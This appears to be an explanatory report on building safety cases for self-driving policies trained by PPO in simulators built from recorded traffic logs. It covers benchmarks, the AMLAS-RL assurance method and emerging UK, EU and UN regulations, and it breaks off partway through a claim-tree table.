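# Safety assurance of driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on recorded driving logs

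## What these driving policies are and how they are trained

A self-driving car needs a component that decides, several times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheels. In one growing line of research, that component is a *policy*, a neural network that maps what the car observes to steering and acceleration. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Training takes place in a simulator because an untrained policy crashes often, and researchers build the simulator's scenes from recordings of real traffic.

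On thousands of simulated scenes held out from training, the better policies now bring more than 99% of vehicles to their destinations, and fewer than 1% collide. Whether these results justify letting a car with such a policy onto a road depends a good deal on what the recordings contain and on who or what controls the other vehicles.

Almost all of this work leaves perception out. The simulator gives the policy a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds instead of raw camera or lidar data. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement "mid-to-end" and explicitly assumes that another system has fully solved perception. One recent exception, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), trains a policy directly from pixels, but it uses DAgger rather than reinforcement learning. DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which a teacher supplies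 the right action for situations the learner gets itself into.

### What a driving log holds

A driving log is a recording of the positions, headings and speeds of all tracked road users in a scene, together with a map. Most researchers take their logs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a public collection from the robotaxi company Waymo. According to Waymo's *Motion*, the dataset's specification, the dataset has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, which Waymo cuts into partly overlapping nine-second windows. At ten samples a second, each window has 91 samples: ten of history, one for the present and 80 of the future.

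The log gives each object's type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), three-dimensional position, velocity, heading and size, with a flag for whether the object was measured at that moment. The map has lane centres, lane and road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs, and the log adds the state of the traffic signals at each step. The log has no camera images. Waymo supplies lidar points and a compressed encoding of the camera views, but only for the first second of each window. A policy that learns from the tracks alone therefore gets no information about turn signals, brake lights or where pedestrians are looking.

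According to the specification, the recordings include both trips driven by a human and trips driven by Waymo's software, without labels to distinguish them. The common description of WOMD as "human driving data" is mostly accurate for the surrounding traffic, but the recording car's own track may show either kind of driver.

Training uses a log in three ways, most commonly to set up the scene. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) place each simulated vehicle where the real one was at the start of the recorded window and give it the real one's final position as its goal. Every goal is known to be reachable in the time allowed, because a road user reached it. However, the endpoint can reveal where the policy should stop. Charraut and colleagues point to recordings that end just short of a traffic signal, where the human had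 stopped for a red light, or in the middle of a junction, where the human was letting others pass. A policy that heads for such a point stops at the right place without having learned why. They recommend routes that continue past the endpoint, which they had to reconstruct themselves. Waymo added example routes for the recording car to the dataset in October 2025.

Logs can also supply the surrounding traffic. In *log replay*, the other road users repeat their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle (the one that the policy under test controls) does. Their motion is as realistic as a recording can be until the ego vehicle departs from what the original car did. After that, a following car that had a clear road in the recording will drive into an ego vehicle that has braked.

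Finally, logs can serve as demonstrations for a policy to imitate. A log holds no pedal or steering readings, so researchers infer the actions from changes in position, heading and speed. Imitation remains the dominant approach, as Charraut and colleagues acknowledge, but small errors carry the policy into situations that no human driver in the data encountered, where it has no example to copy. Some researchers combine the approaches, as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

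### How PPO turns simulated driving into a policy

The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it at OpenAI and, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO improves a policy by trial and error in small, clipped steps. It also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. The policy and the critic often share most of their weights.

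Each round of training begins with the policy driving in a simulator. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and the simulator draws one action from those probabilities and advances the scene by a tenth of a second. The program stores the observation, action and reward in a buffer. This happens in hundreds of scenes at once until the buffer is full. In the 2025 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the buffer holds 524,288 steps.

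The program then works out, for each stored step, whether the action turned out better or worse than the critic had predicted. This quantity is the *advantage*:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation, $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the sum reaches. $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse a single step turned out than the critic predicted. If a vehicle hits another when the critic had predicted no collision, $\delta_t$ is strongly negative, and the actions before the impact receive a share of it that shrinks the earlier they were taken. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$,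 an action one second before the crash receives about 54% of it and an action three seconds before receives about 16%. The critic partly offsets this decay once it has learned to assign low values to situations that lead to crashes.

Last comes the update, which changes the network's weights so as to raise this objective:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

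Here $\theta$ denotes the weights being updated and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ the weights used for the driving. The policy gives action $a_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ after observation $o_t$, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less likely the action has become. (Schulman and colleagues write $r_t$ for this ratio, a letter they also use for the reward.) The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint, where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. The average over the stored steps is $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$.

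Suppose the old policy braked hard with probability 0.10 in some situation, and braking had a positive advantage. Raising that probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, but no further. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective until it reached 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If the probability of an action with negative advantage has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective applies the full penalty. The complete training objective also subtracts the critic's prediction error and adds a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy continues to explore.

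Clipping greatly improved results on seven simulated robotics tasks, where Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping stabilizes learning, and although people sometimes call it "conservative", it does not make the policy drive conservatively. An update that moves the probability of one of two actions from 0.48 to 0.52 stays well inside the clip range, but it changes the behavior of a car that always takes the more probable action. Brief further training can therefore invalidate an earlier test result.

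After a few passes over the buffer, the program discards the stored driving and collects more with the new policy. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same cycle for driving simulators, where the program updates the policy each time new experience fills the buffer. Cornelisse and colleagues make two passes over each buffer, and a run of one billion steps takes roughly 1,900 rounds of collecting and updating.

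PPO in its plain form does not use the recorded actions, so the phrase "trained on driving logs" is misleading. It suggests offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from recorded actions and their recorded outcomes. In PPO, the logs supply the roads, starting positions and goals, and the policy learns the consequences of its actions entirely from simulated driving that it has just done. This helps safety because the policy crashes many thousands of times in training and so gets experience of collisions, which recorded human driving hardly contains. It also creates a risk, because the policy learns any errors in how the simulator's physics and traffic respond to its actions.

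### The simulators and the traffic in them

PPO needs on the order of billions of steps of experience, so progress has depended on simulator speed. The simulator Waymax, described in *Waymax* (2023), runs WOMD scenes on graphics processors or Google's TPU chips. V-Max, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, adds the training code that Waymax lacked and support for other datasets. It also ends the scene if the ego vehicle runs a red light. The best policy that Charraut and colleagues trained in V-Max completed 97.4% of WOMD scenarios. GPUDrive was built for controlling many vehicles at once, and *GPUDrive* reports a raw speed of over a million simulation steps per second.

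PufferDrive is a rebuilt, much faster version of GPUDrive. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a policy to reach 80% of its goals on one consumer graphics card takes about 48 hours in the early simulator Nocturne, 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive. Part of this speed comes from simplifying the simulation. Road users are boxes that move on a flat map, and traffic lights and overpasses were still planned additions when version 2.0 was released in December 2025.

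Besides log replay, there are two common ways to control the other vehicles. One is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following formula that computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its target speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. Unlike a replayed vehicle, an IDM vehicle brakes for an obstacle in front of it. However, it cannot steer around anything and needs a path to follow, which is the lane centre in nuPlan (a planning benchmark with its own recordings) and the logged human path in Waymax.

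In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene. Each copy acts on its own observations, and all of them contribute experience to the same network. *TerraZero* (2026) attributes the appeal of self-play to an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic improves along with the policy and the interactions become harder without anyone designing them. Self-play also generates data efficiently, since a scene with 30 vehicles yields 30 streams of experience. However, the vehicles all have the same habits, so they may interact well for reasons that do not extend to drivers with different habits.

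A collision rate means little without knowing how researchers controlled traffic in both training and testing, since the methods can differ. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) is typical of current practice. The policies train by self-play in PufferDrive for 1.5 billion steps, which takes about nine hours on one modest graphics card. In the main test, the policy controls all 32 vehicles on 10,000 held-out maps, while the tests on other datasets use log replay around a single ego vehicle.

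### A policy that nearly solves its benchmark

The 2025 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, at New York University and the company Puffer.ai, is a good case to examine closely because the task is straightforward and the researchers report their failures in detail. They were building *sim agents*, artificial road users that populate the simulators used to test real systems, rather than a driver for a real car. They wanted these agents to stop crashing by accident.

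Each vehicle receives only the other vehicles within 50 metres, up to 200 points of the road map in the same radius, its own speed and size, and the direction and distance of its goal. These observations include no history, so they don't distinguish a parked car from one that has just stopped. The vehicle chooses among seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles. The reward is 1 for coming within two metres of the goal, with deductions of 0.75 each for a collision and for touching the road edge. The network has about 50,000 weights, which is very small by current standards.

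The policy was trained by self-play in GPUDrive for one billion steps, with up to 64 vehicles in a scene. (The paper gives this figure in its results and table of settings, but the caption to the learning curves gives two billion steps in the same 24 hours.) At a tenth of a second per step, a billion steps is a little over three years of driving, summed over all the vehicles. The authors then tested the policy on 10,000 unseen scenes, again with copies of it controlling every vehicle.

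| Result, averaged over scenes | 10,000 training scenes | 10,000 held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Vehicles that collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Vehicles that went off the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Vehicles that did none of these | 0.13% | 0.14% |

The two columns are nearly the same, which is the study's main finding. With 10,000 or more training scenes, the policy does about as well on new scenes as on those it was trained on, so it has not simply memorized the training scenes. This removes one standard objection to learned policies, at least for new scenes from the same dataset.

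These percentages overstate how well the policy drives, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out, because many of the vehicles counted start right beside their goals and only have to stay put. Without those vehicles, the training score drops to 99.4% of goals reached, with 0.5% of vehicles colliding and 0.6% leaving the road. Averaging over vehicles also hides how many scenes include a failure. In 896 of the 10,000 held-out scenes, about 9%, at least one vehicle crashed, left the road or failed to reach its goal. The researchers put the crash rate at around one every 30 minutes and say this is well below human ability.

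Roundabouts account for 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates, and tight corners, narrow entries, parking lots and crowded junctions recur among the rest. To test the policy further from the data, the researchers took 13 scenes that it handled perfectly and moved the goals behind the vehicles, so that they had to turn round. The share of goals reached fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes restored a perfect score on them, which is encouraging, but this fix requires knowing in advance which situations to add. The benchmark left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

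### Gigaflow and the three million kilometres

Engineers at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported in 2023 that policies trained by reinforcement learning on recorded city driving improved as the scale of training grew. In the largest published demonstration of the effect of scale, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used PPO to train a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy trained for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

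Gigaflow uses no driving logs in training. Its vehicles drive between random points on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, shears and mirrors. Each simulated road user gets randomly drawn reward weights for collisions, red lights, lane keeping and comfort, and receives those weights as an input, so a single network learns driving styles from timid to reckless. No vehicle receives the weights of the others, so each must cope with neighbours it cannot predict.

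The policy then beat specialist systems on three benchmarks it had not trained for, two of which consist of recorded traffic scenes. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The authors reviewed all of them and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by IDM traffic, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 41.7% to scenes that began with the vehicle already in contact with something. They judged their policy at fault and the collision avoidable in only five scenarios. The review looks careful, and the authors published the videos, but they were assessing their own system, and a safety assessor would want somebody else to repeat the review.

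People most often quote a different figure, the policy's average of over three million kilometres, or 17.5 years, of driving between incidents. The paper compares this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and as little as 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco. Taken at face value, these figures make the policy several times safer than a human driver.

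The three million kilometres is the distance a careful driver covers in a simulated town where every other road user is a copy of that driver. The average speed is about 20 km/h, whereas the national human figure covers every kind of road, so the two figures measure different things. To obtain theirs, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to vehicle motion, let the policy act more often per second, and set every road user's reward weights to put safety first. They present the number as evidence that the traffic simulator is stable, and it is quite good evidence of that. They write that methods for transfer to reality are needed before anyone makes claims about the physical world.

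### Why a near-perfect score is not a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence, if true, makes the claim believable. The claim might be that a car with this policy, on certain roads and below a certain speed, will cause no more injuries per kilometre than a competent human driver. A benchmark score is only evidence, and readers who treat it as a safety case have usually assumed the claim and the argument without noticing.

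The 0.44% collision rate shows only that copies of this policy seldom collide with one another over nine seconds, in vehicle-only traffic at junctions without signals, when they have exact knowledge of the vehicles within 50 metres. To apply this result to real roads, someone would have to show that none of these conditions affects it, and some are known to matter. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that PPO policies had almost no collisions in traffic made up of their own copies, but that this result did not carry over to IDM traffic, even after 100 billion training steps.

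Success in one team's simulator also does not transfer easily to another's. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the Gigaflow recipe in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put a policy on a real car. On the test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their two models scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so some shortfall was to be expected, but part of it appears to come from how the simulators define a red-light violation. By their estimate, 84% of the red-light violations they inspected occurred when the light changed after the vehicle had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as an offence, but their training simulator did not.

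The amount of driving is also small. Ten thousand nine-second scenes make 25 hours of traffic, with at most a few dozen vehicles in each scene, while human drivers travel hundreds of thousands of kilometres between serious crashes. More scenes from the same simulator would give a more precise collision rate for that simulator, but they would still lack pedestrians, signals and unfamiliar drivers.

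## Setting the safety claim and the standard it is judged by

Everything in a safety case supports a single top claim. That claim has to specify the system, the conditions in which it will drive, the acceptable level of risk, and the human drivers it will be compared with. "The policy drives safely in cities" defines none of these precisely, so almost any good test result would seem to support it.

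The safety claim should specify the exact network weights, because even a few more minutes of training produce a different network under the same name. It should also specify the rule for choosing an action (always the most probable one, or a random draw), the perception software, the brakes and any run-time safety layer, a separate component that checks the policy's actions and replaces unsafe ones.

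The conditions make up the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the developers intend the system to drive itself. Drawing the domain narrowly is probably the easiest safety measure, since a car that never drives in snow needs no evidence about snow. But the car has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. A policy that receives only a map and a list of nearby objects gets no information about rain, so if the domain excludes rain, another component must detect it and end the trip safely. The domain also has to match the tests. A collision rate from a benchmark without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights cannot support a claim about an ordinary city street.

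### How safe is acceptable

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on Britain's draft safety principles, everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

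The choice of standard greatly affects how a test is judged. Of Gigaflow's 187 collisions in Waymax, a no-fault standard would count roughly the five that its developers blamed on the policy. Careful human drivers routinely make room for other people's mistakes, but a policy that never did so could still meet this standard. The average-driver standard includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a policy could beat it and still drive worse than most sober adults.

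Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with the vehicles than without them. A service could meet the first aim but not the second, for example if it added traffic by drawing passengers off buses. Section 1 defines travelling "safely" as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. What counts as acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on the principles.

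The principles are not yet final. The official text of the Act still marks section 2 as prospective, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of principles. The government published its draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026).

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined or measured one, and because it would add to international requirements. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because early fleets will be too small for statistically meaningful results, local collision records are unreliable in places, and collision figures are available only after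 the decision to authorise. These are good reasons for a regulator, but a developer still needs a number for internal use to judge whether it has tested enough.

The department wants to assess behaviour rather than count collisions. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with pedestrians. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers.

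Inferring how a learned policy will behave in untested scenes from how it drove in tested ones needs its own evidence. A driving examiner can infer a lot from a short test because people who handle ordinary junctions well seldom do something bizarre at the next one. Networks are less consistent. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy began to crash in scenes it had previously driven perfectly when the goals were moved behind the vehicles.

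A policy built on American recordings would have particular difficulty meeting the tenth principle. Where a safety argument relies on human driving data, the draft calls for data from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. WOMD was recorded on US roads and does not label whether a driver was tired or distracted. The department left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere in the regulations, so no principle requires a developer to show why a network acts as it does.

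Industry seems content with this approach. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK supports behaviours over numerical targets and asks for more guidance on applying them. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne present a law firm's objection that a duty to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is weaker than the standard it is meant to express. The objection has merit, because it is hard to imagine a test that would fail a vehicle for being inconsiderate.

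### From the vehicle to the policy

All these standards apply to the whole vehicle, but the engineers training a policy control only one part of it. They need requirements that the policy can meet or fail on its own, and each requirement depends on assumptions about the other parts.

Consider a stationary obstacle in the lane. To stop short of it, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

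$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $t$ is the delay before the brakes take hold and $a$ is the deceleration they deliver. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and dry-road braking of 6 m/s², the distance is 23 metres. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², it is 31 metres. Suppose a policy has learned in a dry-road simulator to start reacting 25 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road the car stops with two metres to spare, and on the wet road it hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, although the network has done exactly the same thing. The requirement therefore has to read "stops in time, provided that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² within half a second", and another branch of the safety case has to show that they do.

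The same formula shows how perception range limits safe speed. If the policy receives data only on objects within 50 metres, as Cornelisse and colleagues' policy did, a car going faster than about 65 km/h on the wet road above cannot stop in time, however well the policy drives. The developer has to extend the range or set a lower maximum speed in the operational design domain.

Assumptions about perception need more detail than a range. They should state which objects the perception system reports, how late, with what error in position and speed, and how often it may miss one altogether. A developer can then divide the acceptable collision rate among the parts:

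$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_{\text{perception}}+\lambda_{\text{vehicle}}+\lambda_{\text{joint}}\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{acceptable}}$$

The first three terms are the rates of collisions caused by the policy, perception, and the brakes and steering. The joint term covers collisions that need two faults at once, and people often leave it out. For example, if a pedestrian's track flickers for half a second, a good policy might slow down, but a policy trained only on perfect tracks might speed up. Testing the policy with perfect inputs and the perception system against labelled images would miss this collision, because each part could pass its own test.

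### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York have developed the most detailed procedure for building this sort of argument. Their original method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, 2021), was for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Each of its six stages produces an argument and the evidence for it, and if a stage fails, the team can return to an earlier one.

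The running example is a simulated wheeled robot that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. The robot learns with DDPG, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from PPO, but the six stages don't depend on the algorithm.

Safety scoping is the same as in AMLAS. The team describes the system, its operating environment and the component, then assigns safety requirements to the component without reference to the technology inside it. After a structured hazard review, the robot had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. AMLAS takes these requirements as correct, so the wider safety case has to justify them.

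**Safety requirements assurance** turns the system's safety requirements into terms that engineers can train for. For a supervised image classifier, that might mean an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. Requirements for reinforcement learning are rarely this simple, because whether an action is safe depends on what comes before and after it. Imrie and colleagues therefore expect the component's requirements to overlap with the system's, and to coincide with them where the policy controls everything, as it does in the robot. They also ask the team to mark requirements that conflict with the goal. For example, the robot could reach its goal sooner by cutting through an unsafe zone, and the engineers should know this before they design a reward.

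The data management stage changes the most. AMLAS requires the training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. AMLAS-RL applies these requirements to the source of the policy's experience, usually a simulator. The source must replicate real dynamics (accuracy), produce inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The training plan must bring the policy back to important situations often enough (balance). The stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.

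In **model learning**, the developers design the reward, train one or more candidates and choose the best using the internal test plan. AMLAS-RL adds the reward function to the development log, because a policy can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. The separate team then carries out **model verification**, looking for failures using measures other than the reward. The robot's verifiers ran random trials and trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. For model checking, they also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further trials and computed the chance of each outcome.

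| Result | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

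The robot met every requirement in the random trials but missed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the three plans. This result supports keeping the verification plan away from the developers, whose own tests had found nothing wrong.

The results also show how easily a weak argument can pass. The safety requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the tests report an average over missions. That average was 15.5 steps, so many missions may have exceeded the limit. The 60.2% success rate is above the 60% threshold by two missions in a thousand, and a robot with a true rate of 58% would pass the same test about one time in ten. Chance could just as easily explain the failing rate of 57.6% near the obstacle, where the robot succeeded 144 times and needed 150 successes to pass.

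The formal statements also contain slips. As printed, the model-checking formula swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team ran the right check, but an assessor should still compare the code with the document, because a formal requirement gives no protection if it specifies the wrong behaviour.

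The last stage, **model deployment**, tests the policy inside the whole system. AMLAS already calls for a log of erroneous outputs, and AMLAS-RL extends it to sequences of states, because the mistake that causes a crash may come several seconds earlier. The robot example stopped before this stage and ran only in simulation, so it provides little evidence about the gap between simulator and road. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

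The data-management stage would be the hardest for a PPO driving policy. The policy's training experience depends on the recordings, the simulator, and the copies of itself it encounters in self-play, so even a complete set of recordings would not make that experience complete.

### What "acceptably safe" means for a system that learns

AMLAS-RL starts from requirements that someone else has already judged acceptable. Seven years earlier, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) examined how to make that judgement. Bragg and Habli's top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and they insist on defining the system, its environment and its stakeholders before arguing for that claim. The people who benefit from a driverless taxi may not be the people who bear its risks, so acceptable safety has to include a fair distribution of risk.

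The argument for the claim is that the system is in one of four states: operating in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already in that state. This argument was designed for a system that keeps learning while in use. A deployed PPO policy usually has frozen weights, so the safety of changes has to be shown in the developer's release process rather than in the car. Each retrained version is a new configuration, and evidence for the old version does not automatically cover it.

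Bragg and Habli also warn that excessive safety constraints can make a system less safe. In their view, an over-protective choice of reward and cost gives up the benefits of learning, while a liberal one may raise the risk. A car that brakes for every uncertain object would have few frontal collisions but might often be hit from behind. This is one reason for the top claim to cover all injuries, including those to people in other vehicles, and not just collisions that the policy causes directly.

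### What the standards and laws require

Four voluntary standards are relevant to a learned policy. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions in electronic systems. It applies to the computer that runs the policy and to the brakes, but it is poorly suited to the policy itself, because a network that runs exactly as trained and pulls out in front of a lorry has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense. ISO 21448 fills much of this gap by covering hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. It directs developers to search for situations that trigger such hazards, including ones they did not foresee.

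ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to artificial intelligence in vehicles, from setting safety requirements for a learned component to managing its data and arguing that it is safe. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and less settled than a full standard.) UL 4600, from the American organisation UL, specifies topics that the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle must address, but sets no maximum crash rate. A developer who follows all four documents must still decide what level of safety is sufficient.

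International law is also moving towards the safety case. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva voted for two matching sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, they require these systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must submit a documented safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and keep an audited safety management system for the life of the vehicle. The rules set no single performance figure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the draft.

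According to Mondaq, the framework also prohibits self-modifying AI. This rules out a policy that keeps learning on the road, but a PPO policy with frozen weights should comply.

A United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July 2026 still lists Regulation No. 185 as a draft, although press reports called both it and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 "adopted". Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. Countries that object, or give notice that they will not apply it from that date, are not bound. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate treaty whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

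In August 2022, the European Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain, show that the system copes with relevant scenarios inside it, and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. In the United States, states do much of the regulating, and California's April 2026 rules also require safety cases.

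None of these laws specifies how to examine the policy as a separate component. A safety case could in principle satisfy them without examining the network's internal workings, if the vehicle did well enough in its tests.

### Does approval move the risk onto the road?

Eriksson (2026) criticises the EU regulation on this point in *A Laboratory on the Road*. He argues that regulators cannot fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave on open roads, and that the regulation addresses this in three ways. It confines the vehicle to an operational design domain, tests how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of how its components work, and relies on road testing and surveillance after the sale. In his view, this dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment, so that vehicles go onto the road with uncertainty that approval has not resolved and the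 public become subjects in an open-ended experiment.

Regulators have a reasonable reply to Eriksson, although the documents that supply it were not written in response to him. The British consultation paper comes close to conceding his description, since it accepts that crash statistics cannot be available when the first vehicles apply for authorisation. Waiting for certainty would therefore mean never authorising any vehicles, while human drivers continue to crash. It is also better to monitor the vehicles under legal powers than to leave monitoring to chance. Britain's Act provides for annual reporting, sanctions and independent investigation, and the UN rules require continuous performance monitoring. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, said in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that they were "not a compromise on safety".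 The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* is more guarded, describing the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

This reply justifies leaving some uncertainty until after deployment, but not uncertainty that a developer could have removed beforehand. Developers of a PPO policy can remove a lot of uncertainty without exposing anyone on a public road to risk, by inspecting the reward, running the network in millions of scenes and comparing the simulator with a real car on a test track. A good safety case should therefore include evidence about the policy itself, even where the law would accept tests of the whole vehicle.

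### A claim tree for a mid-sized city

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city of 300,000 people, using a policy that it trained by PPO in a simulator built from WOMD. Its top claim might read:

> By day, on city streets with speed limits of 50 km/h or less and no snow or ice, vehicles running release 1.0 will cause no more injuries per kilometre than careful and competent drivers on the same streets, and will not increase the risk to pedestrians or cyclists.

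The last condition is included because total risk could fall even if some risk shifted from passengers to pedestrians. It follows the sixth British principle, which is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

The safety claim has two parts. The first is that perception, brakes and steering stay within their stated limits, and the second is that the policy drives acceptably whenever they do. The second part breaks down into six smaller claims, each of which needs evidence.

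| Leaf | What the company must show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Driving that earns a high reward also meets the safety requirements | The policy gains reward by edging through a crossing while people are on it |
| Coverage | The training and test scenes include the dangerous situations that occur on these streets | Local crash records show a kind of conflict that the scenes lack |
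| Simulator validity | Differences between simulated and real driving are too small to hide a collision | The real car takes longer to stop on a test track than in the simulator |
| Failure rate | The policy's collision rate stays within its share of the acceptable total, at a stated level of confidence | The test is too small, or the developers tuned the policy on the test scenes |
| Internal evidence | The network holds and uses the information that safe driving needs, such as a cyclist's speed | The network holds the information, but changing it has no effect on the driving |
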